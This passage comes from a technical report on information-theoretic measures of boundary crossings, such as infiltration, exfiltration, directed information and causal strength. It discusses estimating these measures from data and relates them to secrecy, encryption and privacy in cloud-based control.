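For a small system with known transition probabilities, C_in takes little more computation than infiltration. Mutual information is a concave function of the input distribution, so any local maximum is the global one. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, finds it by repeatedly multiplying the probability of each input by 2ᴰ and rescaling, where D is the relative entropy between the output distribution that this input produces and the average output distribution. In the one-in-a-thousand leak, D is 9.97 bits for the key, so its weight rises from 0.001 to 1. The other 999 values also have a combined weight of 1. After rescaling, the key has probability one half, which is optimal, so the algorithm finishes in one round. Noisy holes usually take more rounds. If the key worked only half the time, capacity would be 0.322 bits, reached when the environment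 holds the key on 40% of steps.

The algorithm must run separately for every state of V, A and P. If these have 15 bits between them and the environment has 20, that means 32,768 runs, each over about a million possible inputs.

What could cross is much harder to calculate over longer periods if the environment can react. Over five steps, an environment that sends one bit per step has 32 fixed sequences to choose from. If it also sees one bit from the system after each step, it has about two billion deterministic strategies. A Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, can avoid listing them all if the recorded state is complete.

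Finding the system that would let the most in from a given environment is a different problem from finding the environment that would get the most into a given system. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) holds the environment fixed and searches for the policy with the most plasticity. The objective is convex in the agent's policy, so some deterministic policy is always optimal, but there can be several local maxima. For each previous state and action, the search covers every way of assigning one action to each state that could come next. With four actions and ten possible next states, that makes 4¹⁰ assignments, or about a million. The method reduces the work by grouping partial choices that have the same effect on the overall probability of each action.

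In a two-state test, the method settled on a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger world with two rooms, the agent headed for the room where every action led to a random place, because random observations gave it the most to respond to.

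## What must be known before each score can be computed?

Almost every number so far came from a system whose rules were given in advance. Someone who scores a real boundary starts with a record of what the system did and perhaps some idea of what influences what. The scores differ in how much more information is required to compute them.

### Records, graphs and responses

Transfer entropy, directed information and infiltration depend only on how often recorded values occur together, so they can be computed from a long enough record. Interventional flow and causal strength also require a causal graph and the target's response to every pairing of an environment state with a system state, including pairings that never occur. Janzing and colleagues point out that nobody can learn those responses from observation, even with the right graph. Ay and Polani take the graph as given, as do Janzing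 and colleagues, who also assume that no hidden variable influences more than one of the observed ones.

| Score | What the record must contain | Causal graph | Responses to states that never occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | Histories of both processes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Directed information | Histories of both processes, including values at the same instant | Needed only for a causal reading | Not needed |
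| Infiltration and exfiltration | Present and next values of V, A, P and E | Not needed | Not needed |
| Interventional flow | How often each state of the source and of the imposed variables occurs | Needed | Needed for new pairings of familiar states |
| Causal strength | How often each combination of direct causes occurs | Needed | Needed for new pairings of familiar states |
| Capacity versions | Nothing, for a given state of the system | Needed | Needed for every environment state allowed |

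The whole score can depend on the last column. Suppose P shows the environment's permanent coin and the interior's next bit always equals the coin. E and P are then always equal, so we can't tell from the record which one the interior copies. Let q be the probability that the interior would follow P if the two differed. The causal strength of the arrow from E to V is then −log₂((1+q)/2), which is 1 bit if the interior copies E, 0 if it copies P, and in between for a mixture. The record is consistent with all of these values. If P differed from E at one step in a hundred, a record of 1,000 steps would contain about ten differences, and the estimate would depend entirely on them.

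### Hidden common causes

An incomplete record can also give a wrong value for infiltration. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) uses a simplified model in which breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, which do not affect each other. Someone who records only those two may still find that one helps to predict the other. According to *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), the apparent transfer runs from the process that the unrecorded cause reaches sooner to the one it reaches later.

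In Critch's model, V, A, P and E make up the whole world, so a hidden cause must be in one of them, and it matters which. Suppose an unrecorded part of the interior tosses a coin at every step. Each toss appears in the active boundary one step later, in the environment two steps later and, by a slow internal route, in the recorded part of the interior three steps later. When a toss is in the environment, the active boundary already shows the next one. The environment therefore predicts the next bit in the recorded interior, and infiltration is 1 bit per step, although nothing has crossed inward. The many-step score is 0 because it conditions on the active boundary's past states.

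If the hidden cause is in an unrecorded part of the environment and acts directly on the interior, influence does cross the boundary, and the only error is attributing it to the wrong part of the environment.

The usual remedy is to record the common driver and condition on it. In *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025), two-variable transfer entropy reported a false link at long delays, and conditioning on the common driver removed it. This works only if the record includes every common driver. *Unified Causality Analysis Based on the Degrees of Freedom* (2024) takes the view that a hidden driver acting alongside a real influence can't be detected without further knowledge of the system. Elvira mentions newer methods that can mark a dependence as possibly due to a hidden driver, though they don't recover the driver itself.

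### Unrecorded perceptions

An unrecorded sense organ causes a different error. In Elvira's example, the third variable in a chain of five is hidden. The second affects the fourth only through the third, but a Granger test wrongly indicates a direct link. This matters because a boundary score is meant to distinguish direct from indirect influence.

Suppose an organism has eyes and ears, but the record covers only the eyes. A sound in the environment is on or off and switches with probability 0.1 at each step. The ear registers it one step late, and the interior copies the ear one step after that. The sound reaches the interior only through the ear, so the boundary has no hole. Infiltration is 0 if the record includes the ear, but 0.211 bits per step if it doesn't. The many-step score without the ear is 0.469 bits because it also uses earlier sounds. If the instrument records the ear but misreads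 it one time in ten, infiltration is still 0.12 bits.

Measurement noise can also hide real influences. Elvira simulated a five-variable chain for 500 steps, 500 times, with increasing measurement noise. A Granger test found every true link up to a noise level of 1, but only 82% of them at 1.5 and 38% at 2. A method that modelled the noise found every true link at every level, but 69% of the links it reported at the highest level were false.

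### Too coarse a time step

Even a complete record can give misleading scores if its time step is too long. In the original four-bit system, where each toss travels from E to P to V to A, the boundary is intact and infiltration is 0. If we record only every second step, a toss gets from the environment to the interior between recordings. The record misses its passage through P, so infiltration becomes 1 bit per recorded step. Elvira gives the general rule for linear systems in which the next state depends only on the present one. Recording every second step replaces the matrix of influences with its square, which can contain influences that the original lacks.

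Sparse sampling can also reverse the apparent direction of influence. Suppose an interior tosses a coin at every odd moment and, at every even moment, repeats the result it held three moments earlier. The environment copies the interior one moment late, so influence runs only outward. The record includes the interior's current bit but not its memory. If every moment is recorded, infiltration is 0 and exfiltration is 1 bit. If only the even moments are recorded, infiltration is 1 bit and exfiltration is 0. At each recorded moment, the environment holds the toss that the interior will repeat at the next one. The environment's own next recorded value comes from a toss made between the two records, so the interior's recorded bit does not predict it.

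*Spurious causalities due to low temporal resolution* (2012) describes a milder version of this problem, in which a low sampling rate makes one-way coupling look two-way. Statisticians and economists already knew of it, but physicists had mostly overlooked it.

### When directed information has a causal reading

Under some conditions, recorded data can replace an experiment. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, assumes that the order and graph of the variables are known, and that each variable is a function of some earlier variables and an independent disturbance. The functions need not be known.

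Raginsky extends directed information from sequences to any two sets of variables, S and T. The directed information from T to S is the average relative entropy between the distribution of T when S is observed and its distribution when S is set by intervention. It therefore measures the error in using observations of S to infer its effect on T, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. For two lamps controlled by the same coin toss, it is 1 bit in each direction, which is all the information the lamps share, even though neither lamp influences the other. If X influences Z through a chain, the directed information from Z to X is 0, so the observed effect of X on Z is its causal effect.

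Feedback alone doesn't spoil the causal reading, since causal conditioning still gives the same probabilities as intervention. What spoils it is an unrecorded common cause, and the repair is Pearl's back-door adjustment. The researcher looks for a third set of variables, Z, that S doesn't affect. If the directed information from T to S is zero once Z is known, then

p(t | do(s)) = Σ p(t | s,z) p(z)

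with the sum over the values z, and every term on the right can come from a record. For example, suppose a coin toss reaches the environment after one step and the interior after two, and nothing passes between them. The interior seems to copy the environment. If Z is the original toss, the environment adds nothing to it, and the formula gives the interior's next bit even odds whatever value the environment is set to.

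Raginsky states the result as "if and only if", but only the "if" part holds, and Tsur and colleagues state only that part. Suppose S copies a hidden coin, and T records whether that coin matches a visible coin Z. The conditional directed information from T to S is 1 bit, yet the formula correctly gives probability 1/2 for each value of T, whatever the value of S, because the errors for the two values of Z cancel.

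*An Information Theoretic Measure of Judea Pearl's Identifiability and Causal Influence* (2013) objects that Raginsky covers only one of the simplest cases in which a record is enough, and that Pearl's full rules settle more cases. The notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* is more favorable, saying that Raginsky's paper shook its writer's earlier opinion that these measures ignore confounding.

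*Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* (Wieczorek and Roth, 2019) gives a two-step procedure that first uses conditional directed information to find the common causes, then uses conditional mutual information to measure the effect. When applied to boundaries, the second step misses the permanent coin, as infiltration does.

### What passive data cannot settle

A score computed from a record can depend only on the probabilities of recorded histories. If two mechanisms give every history the same probability, a longer record improves the estimates of those probabilities but cannot distinguish the mechanisms. This is true of the perfect swap and the two bits that invert themselves, and of the permanent coin.

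Elvira describes a much larger family of such cases. Suppose a system has n hidden quantities, each step multiplies them by a matrix and adds Gaussian noise, and instruments record mixtures of them. Any invertible change of coordinates for the hidden quantities gives another model with exactly the same observations. This change has n² free parameters, and an arrow in one model may be missing from another. Anyone who tries to reconstruct an unrecorded piece of boundary from its effects faces this ambiguity.

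Several models with different causal arrows can fit the same readings equally well. This ambiguity disappears if the researcher knows how the instruments work and the instruments give enough readings to recover every hidden quantity. With fewer readings than hidden quantities, some ambiguity remains. Knowing that certain links are physically impossible also reduces it, as with heart electrodes too far apart to affect each other directly. Researchers commonly choose the model with the fewest arrows, but this doesn't show that it is the true one.

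### Estimating causal strength from data

Janzing and colleagues give the following procedure for an arrow from X to Y, where Z is Y's other cause, when the graph is known and the record is rich enough.

1. Fit Y as a function of X, Z and noise, and work out the noise value for each recorded case.
2. Split the record in half and leave the first half alone.
3. In the second half, shuffle the values of X among the cases. Recalculate each Y from its shuffled X and its own Z and noise.
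4. Put the original X back beside the new Y, and estimate the relative entropy between the two halves.

Suppose the fitted rule is Y = 2X + Z + noise, and one case has X = 1, Z = 0.5 and Y = 2.7. The noise must have been 0.2. If the shuffle gives X = −1, the altered case keeps X = 1 and Z = 0.5, but its Y becomes −1.3. The shuffle supplies the input that the attacker would, and each arrow to be cut needs its own shuffle. Finally, the two distributions differ if cases in the untouched half lie closer to one another than to cases in the altered half.

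In their tests, Janzing and colleagues fitted linear rules by ridge regression, which keeps the coefficients small. With a single arrow and Gaussian noise, they compared the estimates with the exact values for samples of 1,000 and 2,000, splitting each sample evenly between the two sides of the comparison. Some estimates from the smaller sample were clearly biased, and those from the larger one were more reliable. They thought the bias would be hard to correct because it depends on the distributions involved. They also drew 100 random sets of coefficients for fully connected systems, with 1,000 samples each, and saw no marked loss of accuracy between three variables and six.

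The time-series test used the Gaussian swap and repeatedly halved the noise parameter ε from 1/2 to 1/1,024, which raised the true strength from 1 bit to 10. The series had 5,000 or 50,000 steps. Once ε fell to about 1/64, where the true strength is 6 bits, the errors were large. Janzing and colleagues suggest that the true value is growing toward infinity there. With almost no noise, the real data lie close to a thin surface, while the altered data fill the space around it.

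The procedure also cannot supply responses that are missing from the record, although it may seem to. If E and P are always equal, ridge regression gives them equal weights, so the hole and the eye would appear equally strong, whichever of them carries the signal.

### Short records

The observational scores need no fitted mechanism, but estimating them from data introduces errors. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, counts how often each combination of values occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (2025) describes a substantial upward bias in this estimate when the counts are sparse, and offers a corrected measure. The bias arises because chance patterns in a short record look like predictive information. When the true value is zero, these errors can't cancel out because the estimate can't be negative.

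Tsur and colleagues report the size of this bias for directed information. If there is no influence, the estimate in nats, multiplied by twice the number of steps, follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of free parameters being tested. The same reasoning applies to infiltration. If V, A, P and E are one bit each and every combination occurs, there are 24 parameters, so an intact boundary's score, estimated from 1,000 steps, would average about 0.017 bits. With two bits each, there are 2,880 parameters, and it takes 120,000 steps to get the bias that low.

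Estimates of transfer entropy can be too low as well as too high. In simulations for *Identifying Influential and Vulnerable Nodes in Interaction Networks* (2024), very short series gave estimates below the true value of 1 bit, and adding unrelated processes made the underestimate worse. When the true value was zero, adding those processes pushed the estimate above zero.

The standard check is to shuffle the source many times, recompute the score each time, and see whether the real score exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. For infiltration, the shuffle should exchange environment values only between moments with the same V, A and P. Otherwise it also destroys the ordinary relation between the environment and the system, so the check no longer tests for infiltration alone. The restricted shuffle leaves the forecast from V, A and P as it was, which corresponds to ignoring an arrow. Exchanging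 values freely, as in the procedure for causal strength, gives the response to cutting the arrow. Counting fails for records with many variables or continuous values, and Tsur and colleagues survey estimators that use neural networks instead.

### Worlds that can be reset

An experimenter who can set the environment avoids most of these problems. If, at widely separated moments, the experimenter replaces the environment's state with a random draw from its usual distribution and leaves V, A and P unchanged, the environment is independent of the system at those moments. Infiltration, interventional flow and causal strength then all equal the interventional flow of the undisturbed system. With real organisms, an experimenter can rarely replace the whole environment without affecting the boundary.

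The required information is easy to get in a simulated world. The complete state is available, so there are no hidden causes or unrecorded senses, and the simulation sets the time step. The experimenter can put the world into any state, run it for one step, reset it and repeat. A four-bit system has 16 states, and 1,000 runs from each would measure a 10% copying error to within about one percentage point. The resulting table of transition probabilities, together with a starting distribution, determines every score in this report that is defined on states and their probabilities. The experimenter still has to choose the starting distribution and decide which variables count as V, A, P and E.

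One run is then enough for the permanent coin. The experimenter sets E to heads and P to tails, a combination that would never occur on its own, and sees which one the interior copies.

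## Do inward and outward crossings need different scores?

Swapping V with E and A with P turns Critch's infiltration score into the exfiltration score. But people mind inward crossings mainly because outsiders might influence the interior, and outward crossings mainly because outsiders might learn about it. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) describes a similar ambiguity in neuroscience, where "information flow" can mean either that one brain area drives another, whatever the content, or that information about one particular thing, such as a picture on a screen, travels from area to area.

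### Where learning and influence come apart

In each of the next four systems, the interior holds a secret, a fair coin toss, and a hole carries something out to a listener in the environment. A and P are empty.

| System | Exfiltration | Interventional flow | Causal strength | What listeners learn about the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The secret reaches one listener | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. The secret, scrambled with a random key, reaches one listener; the key stays inside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
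| 3. The secret reaches eight listeners | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 4. The secret reaches one listener, and a card in a locked drawer outside also shows it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Interventional flow is 1 bit in every row. This is reasonable as a measure of influence, because a different interior would have changed what the listener received. No score matches the last column in every row.

Exfiltration measures what a leak adds for an observer who knows the whole environment, which in the fourth system includes the card in the drawer. The listener hasn't opened the drawer, so the leak gives the listener a full bit. If the listener had already read the card, 0 would be the right score for secrecy, although the interior would still control what the listener hears. A secrecy score should therefore condition on what the listener already knows, not on the whole environment. Conditioning is unsuitable for measuring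 influence, as the environment's permanent coin showed.

The third system is what Janzing and colleagues call broadcasting. Its causal strength is 8 bits only because each listener counts as a separate target, as V and A could earlier. If the listeners pool what they know, the extra copies reveal no more of the secret. If they are strangers, it may matter that eight people know the secret instead of one, but we would measure that by counting people rather than bits.

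### Encryption

In the second system, the interior generates a key K by a fresh fair coin toss, and the hole carries the exclusive-or of K and a message M. The interior alone determines this bit, so exfiltration is 1 bit. But the bit is a fair coin toss whether M is 0 or 1, so the listener learns nothing about M from it. Exfiltration would also be 1 bit if the hole carried the plain message or noise unrelated to M.

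What the leak reveals depends on what happens to the key:

- If the listener already has the key, the scrambled bit reveals the message, and exfiltration is still 1 bit.
- If the key leaks through the hole later, exfiltration is 1 bit at each of the two steps. The listener learns nothing about M at the first step and all of it at the second.
- If the interior later announces the key through the active boundary, exfiltration stays at 1 bit in total, and the listener again ends up with the message.

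The last case is awkward for any score that tries to count only the bits about M. Suppose the score at each step is what the next P and E reveal about M to someone who knows the present A, P and E. It is 0 when the scrambled bit leaks, because that bit alone is independent of M. It is also 0 after the announcement, because anyone who knows both the scrambled bit and the key already knows M. The message got out, but neither the hole nor the proper channel carried it alone. Exfiltration scored the leak as 1 bit, which looked like a false alarm at the time, but the announcement would have been harmless without that leak. A cautious scorer who can't be sure the key will stay secret therefore has reason to prefer exfiltration.

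*Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* also uses secrecy to define intrinsic flow. It assumes that intrinsic flow exists when the source and the target's later state could agree on a secret while the target's own past acts as an eavesdropper. By that standard the scrambled leak is still a full bit, because the interior and the listener both end up holding the scrambled bit. But the test only covers whether the two sides could share some secret, and a person worried about privacy usually cares about a particular one.

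All these scores also assume a listener with unlimited computing power. Suppose the interior encrypts 1,000 random bits with a 128-bit key. A listener who has the ciphertext lacks only the key, so at most 128 bits of uncertainty about the message remain, and the ciphertext carries at least 872 bits about it. But a listener who can't search 2¹²⁸ keys still can't read the message.

Tanaka, Skoglund and colleagues (2017), in *Directed Information as Privacy Measure in Cloud-based Control*, argue for a secrecy score that has nearly the same form as exfiltration. In their setting a client lets a cloud operator steer a machine. The operator carries out the task faithfully but tries to infer the machine's private state X from the client's reports Y. They adopt four postulates:

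1. The loss of privacy is the improvement in the operator's ability to predict the private state.
2. Recoding the private state without losing anything relevant to the report leaves the loss unchanged.
3. Past reports and the operator's past commands U are public.
4. The total loss is the sum of the losses at each step.

Apart from a choice of units, only one measure satisfies all four, and it is directed information causally conditioned on the commands:

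Σₜ I(Xᵗ; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹, Uᵗ⁻¹)

Exfiltration replaces the private state with V, the report with the next P and E, and the operator's memory with the present A, P and E. The memory matters for secrecy because a score without it can count the same secret twice, just as infiltration repeatedly counted the toss that kept re-entering the interior.

A measure of this kind limits how well anyone can guess a secret. Suppose the secret is one of 1,024 equally likely values and the listener gains 2 bits about it. By Fano's inequality, which Tanaka and colleagues use, the listener's best guess is wrong at least 71% of the time. But 2 bits is an average, and it could come from a leak that reveals the whole secret one time in five. Tanaka and colleagues leave open whether a worst-case version of the measure would satisfy similar postulates. They also point out that encryption can't always help. For example,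 if households share a battery store, its operator has to see how much power flows to each home, although a household could blur the pattern with a small battery of its own.

### Several leaks at once

Auditing a boundary with many holes one hole at a time can fail, as Janzing and colleagues' error-correcting code shows. An encoder copies one fair bit onto an odd number of wires, and a decoder takes the majority value. With three wires, cutting one has no effect because the other two still agree, so its causal strength is 0. If two separate attackers each cut one wire and feed in random bits, the decoder is right three times in four, and the two wires' joint strength is 0.415 bits. Cutting all three gives 1 bit. With 101 wires, any 50 have a joint strength of 0.

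An auditor who cut the wires one at a time would therefore report all three as harmless. But a listener who taps any one of them learns the whole secret, so for secrecy each wire alone counts as 1 bit, and sealing two of the three does not protect the secret.

Two holes can also leak a message only in combination. If one carries M⊕K (the exclusive-or of message and key) and the other carries K, neither alone reveals anything about M, but a listener with access to both learns it. Sealing either hole stops this leak. James and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty with three time series, one of which is the exclusive-or of the other two. Every pair is independent, so a network map drawn from pairwise scores shows three unconnected nodes. They suggest using a hypergraph, in which one link can join more than two nodes.

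Adding up is not the only thing that fails. A larger set of arrows can have a *lower* causal strength than one of its members. Suppose the interior holds a bit that is 0 nine times in ten and an exact copy of it. Each passes through its own hole to a gate outside, which outputs 1 if they differ. The gate always outputs 0. If an attacker cuts one wire and feeds in a random draw, the gate outputs 0 with probability 0.9 when the other bit is 0, but only 0.1 when it is 1. The strength is

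0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits

If two attackers cut both wires, the gate outputs 0 with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 in every case, and the strength is log₂(1/0.82) = 0.286 bits. Cutting one wire scores higher because it would have a large effect in the rare state, and cutting the second wire as well greatly reduces that effect. Janzing and colleagues print a different pair of arrows for this example, but their formulas fit the two arrows into the gate. By their own rule that strengths add over targets, the printed pair would score 0.938 bits.

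They prove that adding arrows to a set can't lower its causal strength when the arrows share a target and their sources are independent of each other and of the target's other causes. Without that condition, a low causal strength for a whole boundary doesn't guarantee that each of its holes is weak. In contrast, observing more outputs never reduces what a listener learns. In this example, a listener learns nothing from the gate's output.

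### Learning by steering

An outsider can also learn about an interior without receiving anything from it. *Bidirectional Information Flow and the Roles of Privacy Masks in Cloud-Based Control* (Pedram, Tanaka and Hale, 2019) studies a cloud operator who steers a client's machine. The client can add random noise to the reports it sends and to the commands it receives. If the machine has no noise of its own and the client follows the commands exactly, an operator who knows the starting state can calculate every later state from the commands, even if the client reports nothing.

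Pedram and colleagues take the full mutual information between the machine's state and the operator's estimate as the loss of privacy, and use the conservation law to split it into an outward part and an inward part. In their example the machine's own noise has variance 0.05 and the client adds no noise to the commands. Their formula then gives these losses, in bits per step:

| Variance of the noise added to reports | Outward part | Inward part | Total |
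|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.34 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 3.33 | 3.40 |

Adding noise to the reports improves privacy at first, but adding more eventually reduces it. The operator bases commands on the noisy reports, so large errors lead to large commands, which move the machine a lot. The operator knows those commands and therefore knows most of what determines the machine's position. The outward score would fall to 0.07 bits, so using it alone would make privacy look nearly perfect.

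The two studies, which share an author, disagree about whether the operator's knowledge of the commands' effects is a loss to the client. The 2017 postulates don't treat it as one because the commands are public, but Pedram and colleagues do. At a boundary, it seems better to count this knowledge once, as part of the inward crossing. Someone who plants an idea in another person's mind knows that the idea is there, but the wrong is planting it. A report of exfiltration alone would still mislead anyone who reads it as the total of what outsiders know, because it leaves this knowledge out.

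Conversely, secrecy can protect against steering. In the earlier example, where a hole lets the environment either flip the interior's bit or leave it alone, infiltration is 1 bit. An outsider who has seen the current bit can set the next one at will, but an outsider who hasn't seen it can't, because an unknown bit is still unknown after being flipped. Infiltration is the same in both cases because it measures how far the interior's next state depends on the outside. A measure of deliberate control would also have to specify what the outsider knows.

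### Following one message

Secrecy concerns a particular secret, so a score could be defined for that secret. Venkatesh and colleagues developed such a measure for brains and other networks. They object that Granger causality and directed information don't show what an influence is about. They had earlier found feedback networks in which the stronger Granger influence runs opposite to the direction of the message.

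Their model is a set of nodes that send signals to one another in discrete steps. A message M enters at the start, and each node may add randomness of its own. A connection carries *M-information flow* at a given step if, for some set S of the other signals sent at that step (possibly none),

I(M; signal | S) > 0

The definition includes the set S because a message can be split across connections. If one connection carries M⊕Z, where Z is a random bit, and another carries Z, then neither signal alone depends on M. A test that checked each signal separately would find that the message vanished and then reappeared at the receiver. With either signal as S, the other reveals M, so the definition flags both connections. Venkatesh and colleagues proved that whenever a node's output depends on M, an unbroken path of flagged connections leads from the point where M entered to that node.

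In *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover examine odd consequences of the definition. One is that it flags the connection carrying Z even if the node that sends Z never received anything about M. They call such a node an orphan. An obvious repair, tracing paths back from the output and discarding those that don't reach the message, can leave only a path through Z. Suppose one connection carries M⊕Z while another carries both M and Z to a node that passes on only Z. The definition no longer flags M⊕Z, because M⊕Z reveals nothing about M on its own and adds nothing for anyone who already has the pair.

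They tried two alternatives. One lets S contain functions of the other signals, so the test can use Z without using M. That restores M⊕Z but leaves orphans, and it can't be computed in general because there is no limit on the functions to try. The other is a counterfactual test, which counts a connection if, with all the random choices held fixed, a different M would have changed its signal in at least one case. This flags M⊕Z but not Z, and leaves no orphans. It also flags M⊕Z after every copy of Z has disappeared, when no one could recover the message.

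No purely observational measure can reproduce the counterfactual answer. Suppose a node generates Z itself and sends M⊕Z by one route and Z by another to a receiver that combines them. Swapping the two signals does not change their joint distribution with M, so an observational measure gives both routes the same result. If it guarantees an unbroken path, it must flag at least one route and therefore both, even though M has no effect on Z.

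The counterfactual definition is better for measuring influence across a boundary because it doesn't flag the key Z, which would stay the same if the message M changed. The observational definition is better for secrecy because it does flag Z, and a listener who already holds M⊕Z needs only Z to recover M.

As it stands, M-information flow gives a yes or no, and S can be any set of signals, including ones that no listener could intercept. With 20 connections there are 524,288 sets to check for each. A boundary score could instead fix S as the listener's record L and keep the number of bits:

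leak of M at step t = I(M; Lₜ₊₁ | Lₜ)

If the listener forgets nothing, these terms add up to everything the listener has learned about M since the start. For the four systems in the first table, this score is 1, 0, 1 and 1 bits (last column). But the score also includes what the listener learns through the active boundary, and the case of the announced key shows that no simple conditioning separates that from the leak.

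### Varying the outside and varying the inside

An experimenter tests for infiltration by varying the environment and observing the interior, and tests for exfiltration by doing the reverse. In a simulated world, the two tests are equally easy. Venkatesh and colleagues note that their counterfactual definition can be used on a simulated artificial neural network, where a researcher can rerun the same case with a different message.

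The inward experiment is partly possible with a person. An experimenter could use a coin toss to decide whether to switch on a magnetic field, with no sight or sound to reveal it, and see whether the person's behaviour differs. The toss is independent of the person's state, so the three one-step scores agree for that route. The person changes between trials, so the result is an average over the states that occurred. Infiltration covers the interior's next state as well as the next action, so an experimenter who watches only actions will miss any influence that hasn't yet affected behaviour. Detecting it sooner requires measuring the interior.

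The outward experiment is harder because the experimenter has to change the interior as well as observe it. A full test would replace the person's thoughts or memories with a random draw while leaving their perceptions, their actions and the outside world unchanged. Any method of doing so that avoids the senses is itself an infiltration, so the experiment would cause an inward crossing in order to measure an outward one.

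Using the senses is gentler, but the exfiltration score can then miss leaks. If the experimenter shows the person a card, the card is part of the environment, and exfiltration conditions on it. A leak revealing which card the person saw would therefore score 0, as in the system with the locked drawer.

Naming a message and a listener avoids both problems. The experimenter shows the person one of two cards, chosen at random, and a colleague who hasn't seen it tries to identify it from the readings of instruments outside. If the colleague is right nine times in ten for each card, the leak is 0.531 bits. Nobody has to touch the interior, because the message enters by the proper channel and the test concerns only how it gets out. The test covers only secrets that an experimenter can present, so it can't show whether the same instruments would pick up an old memory or an intention, which the person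 may most want to keep private.
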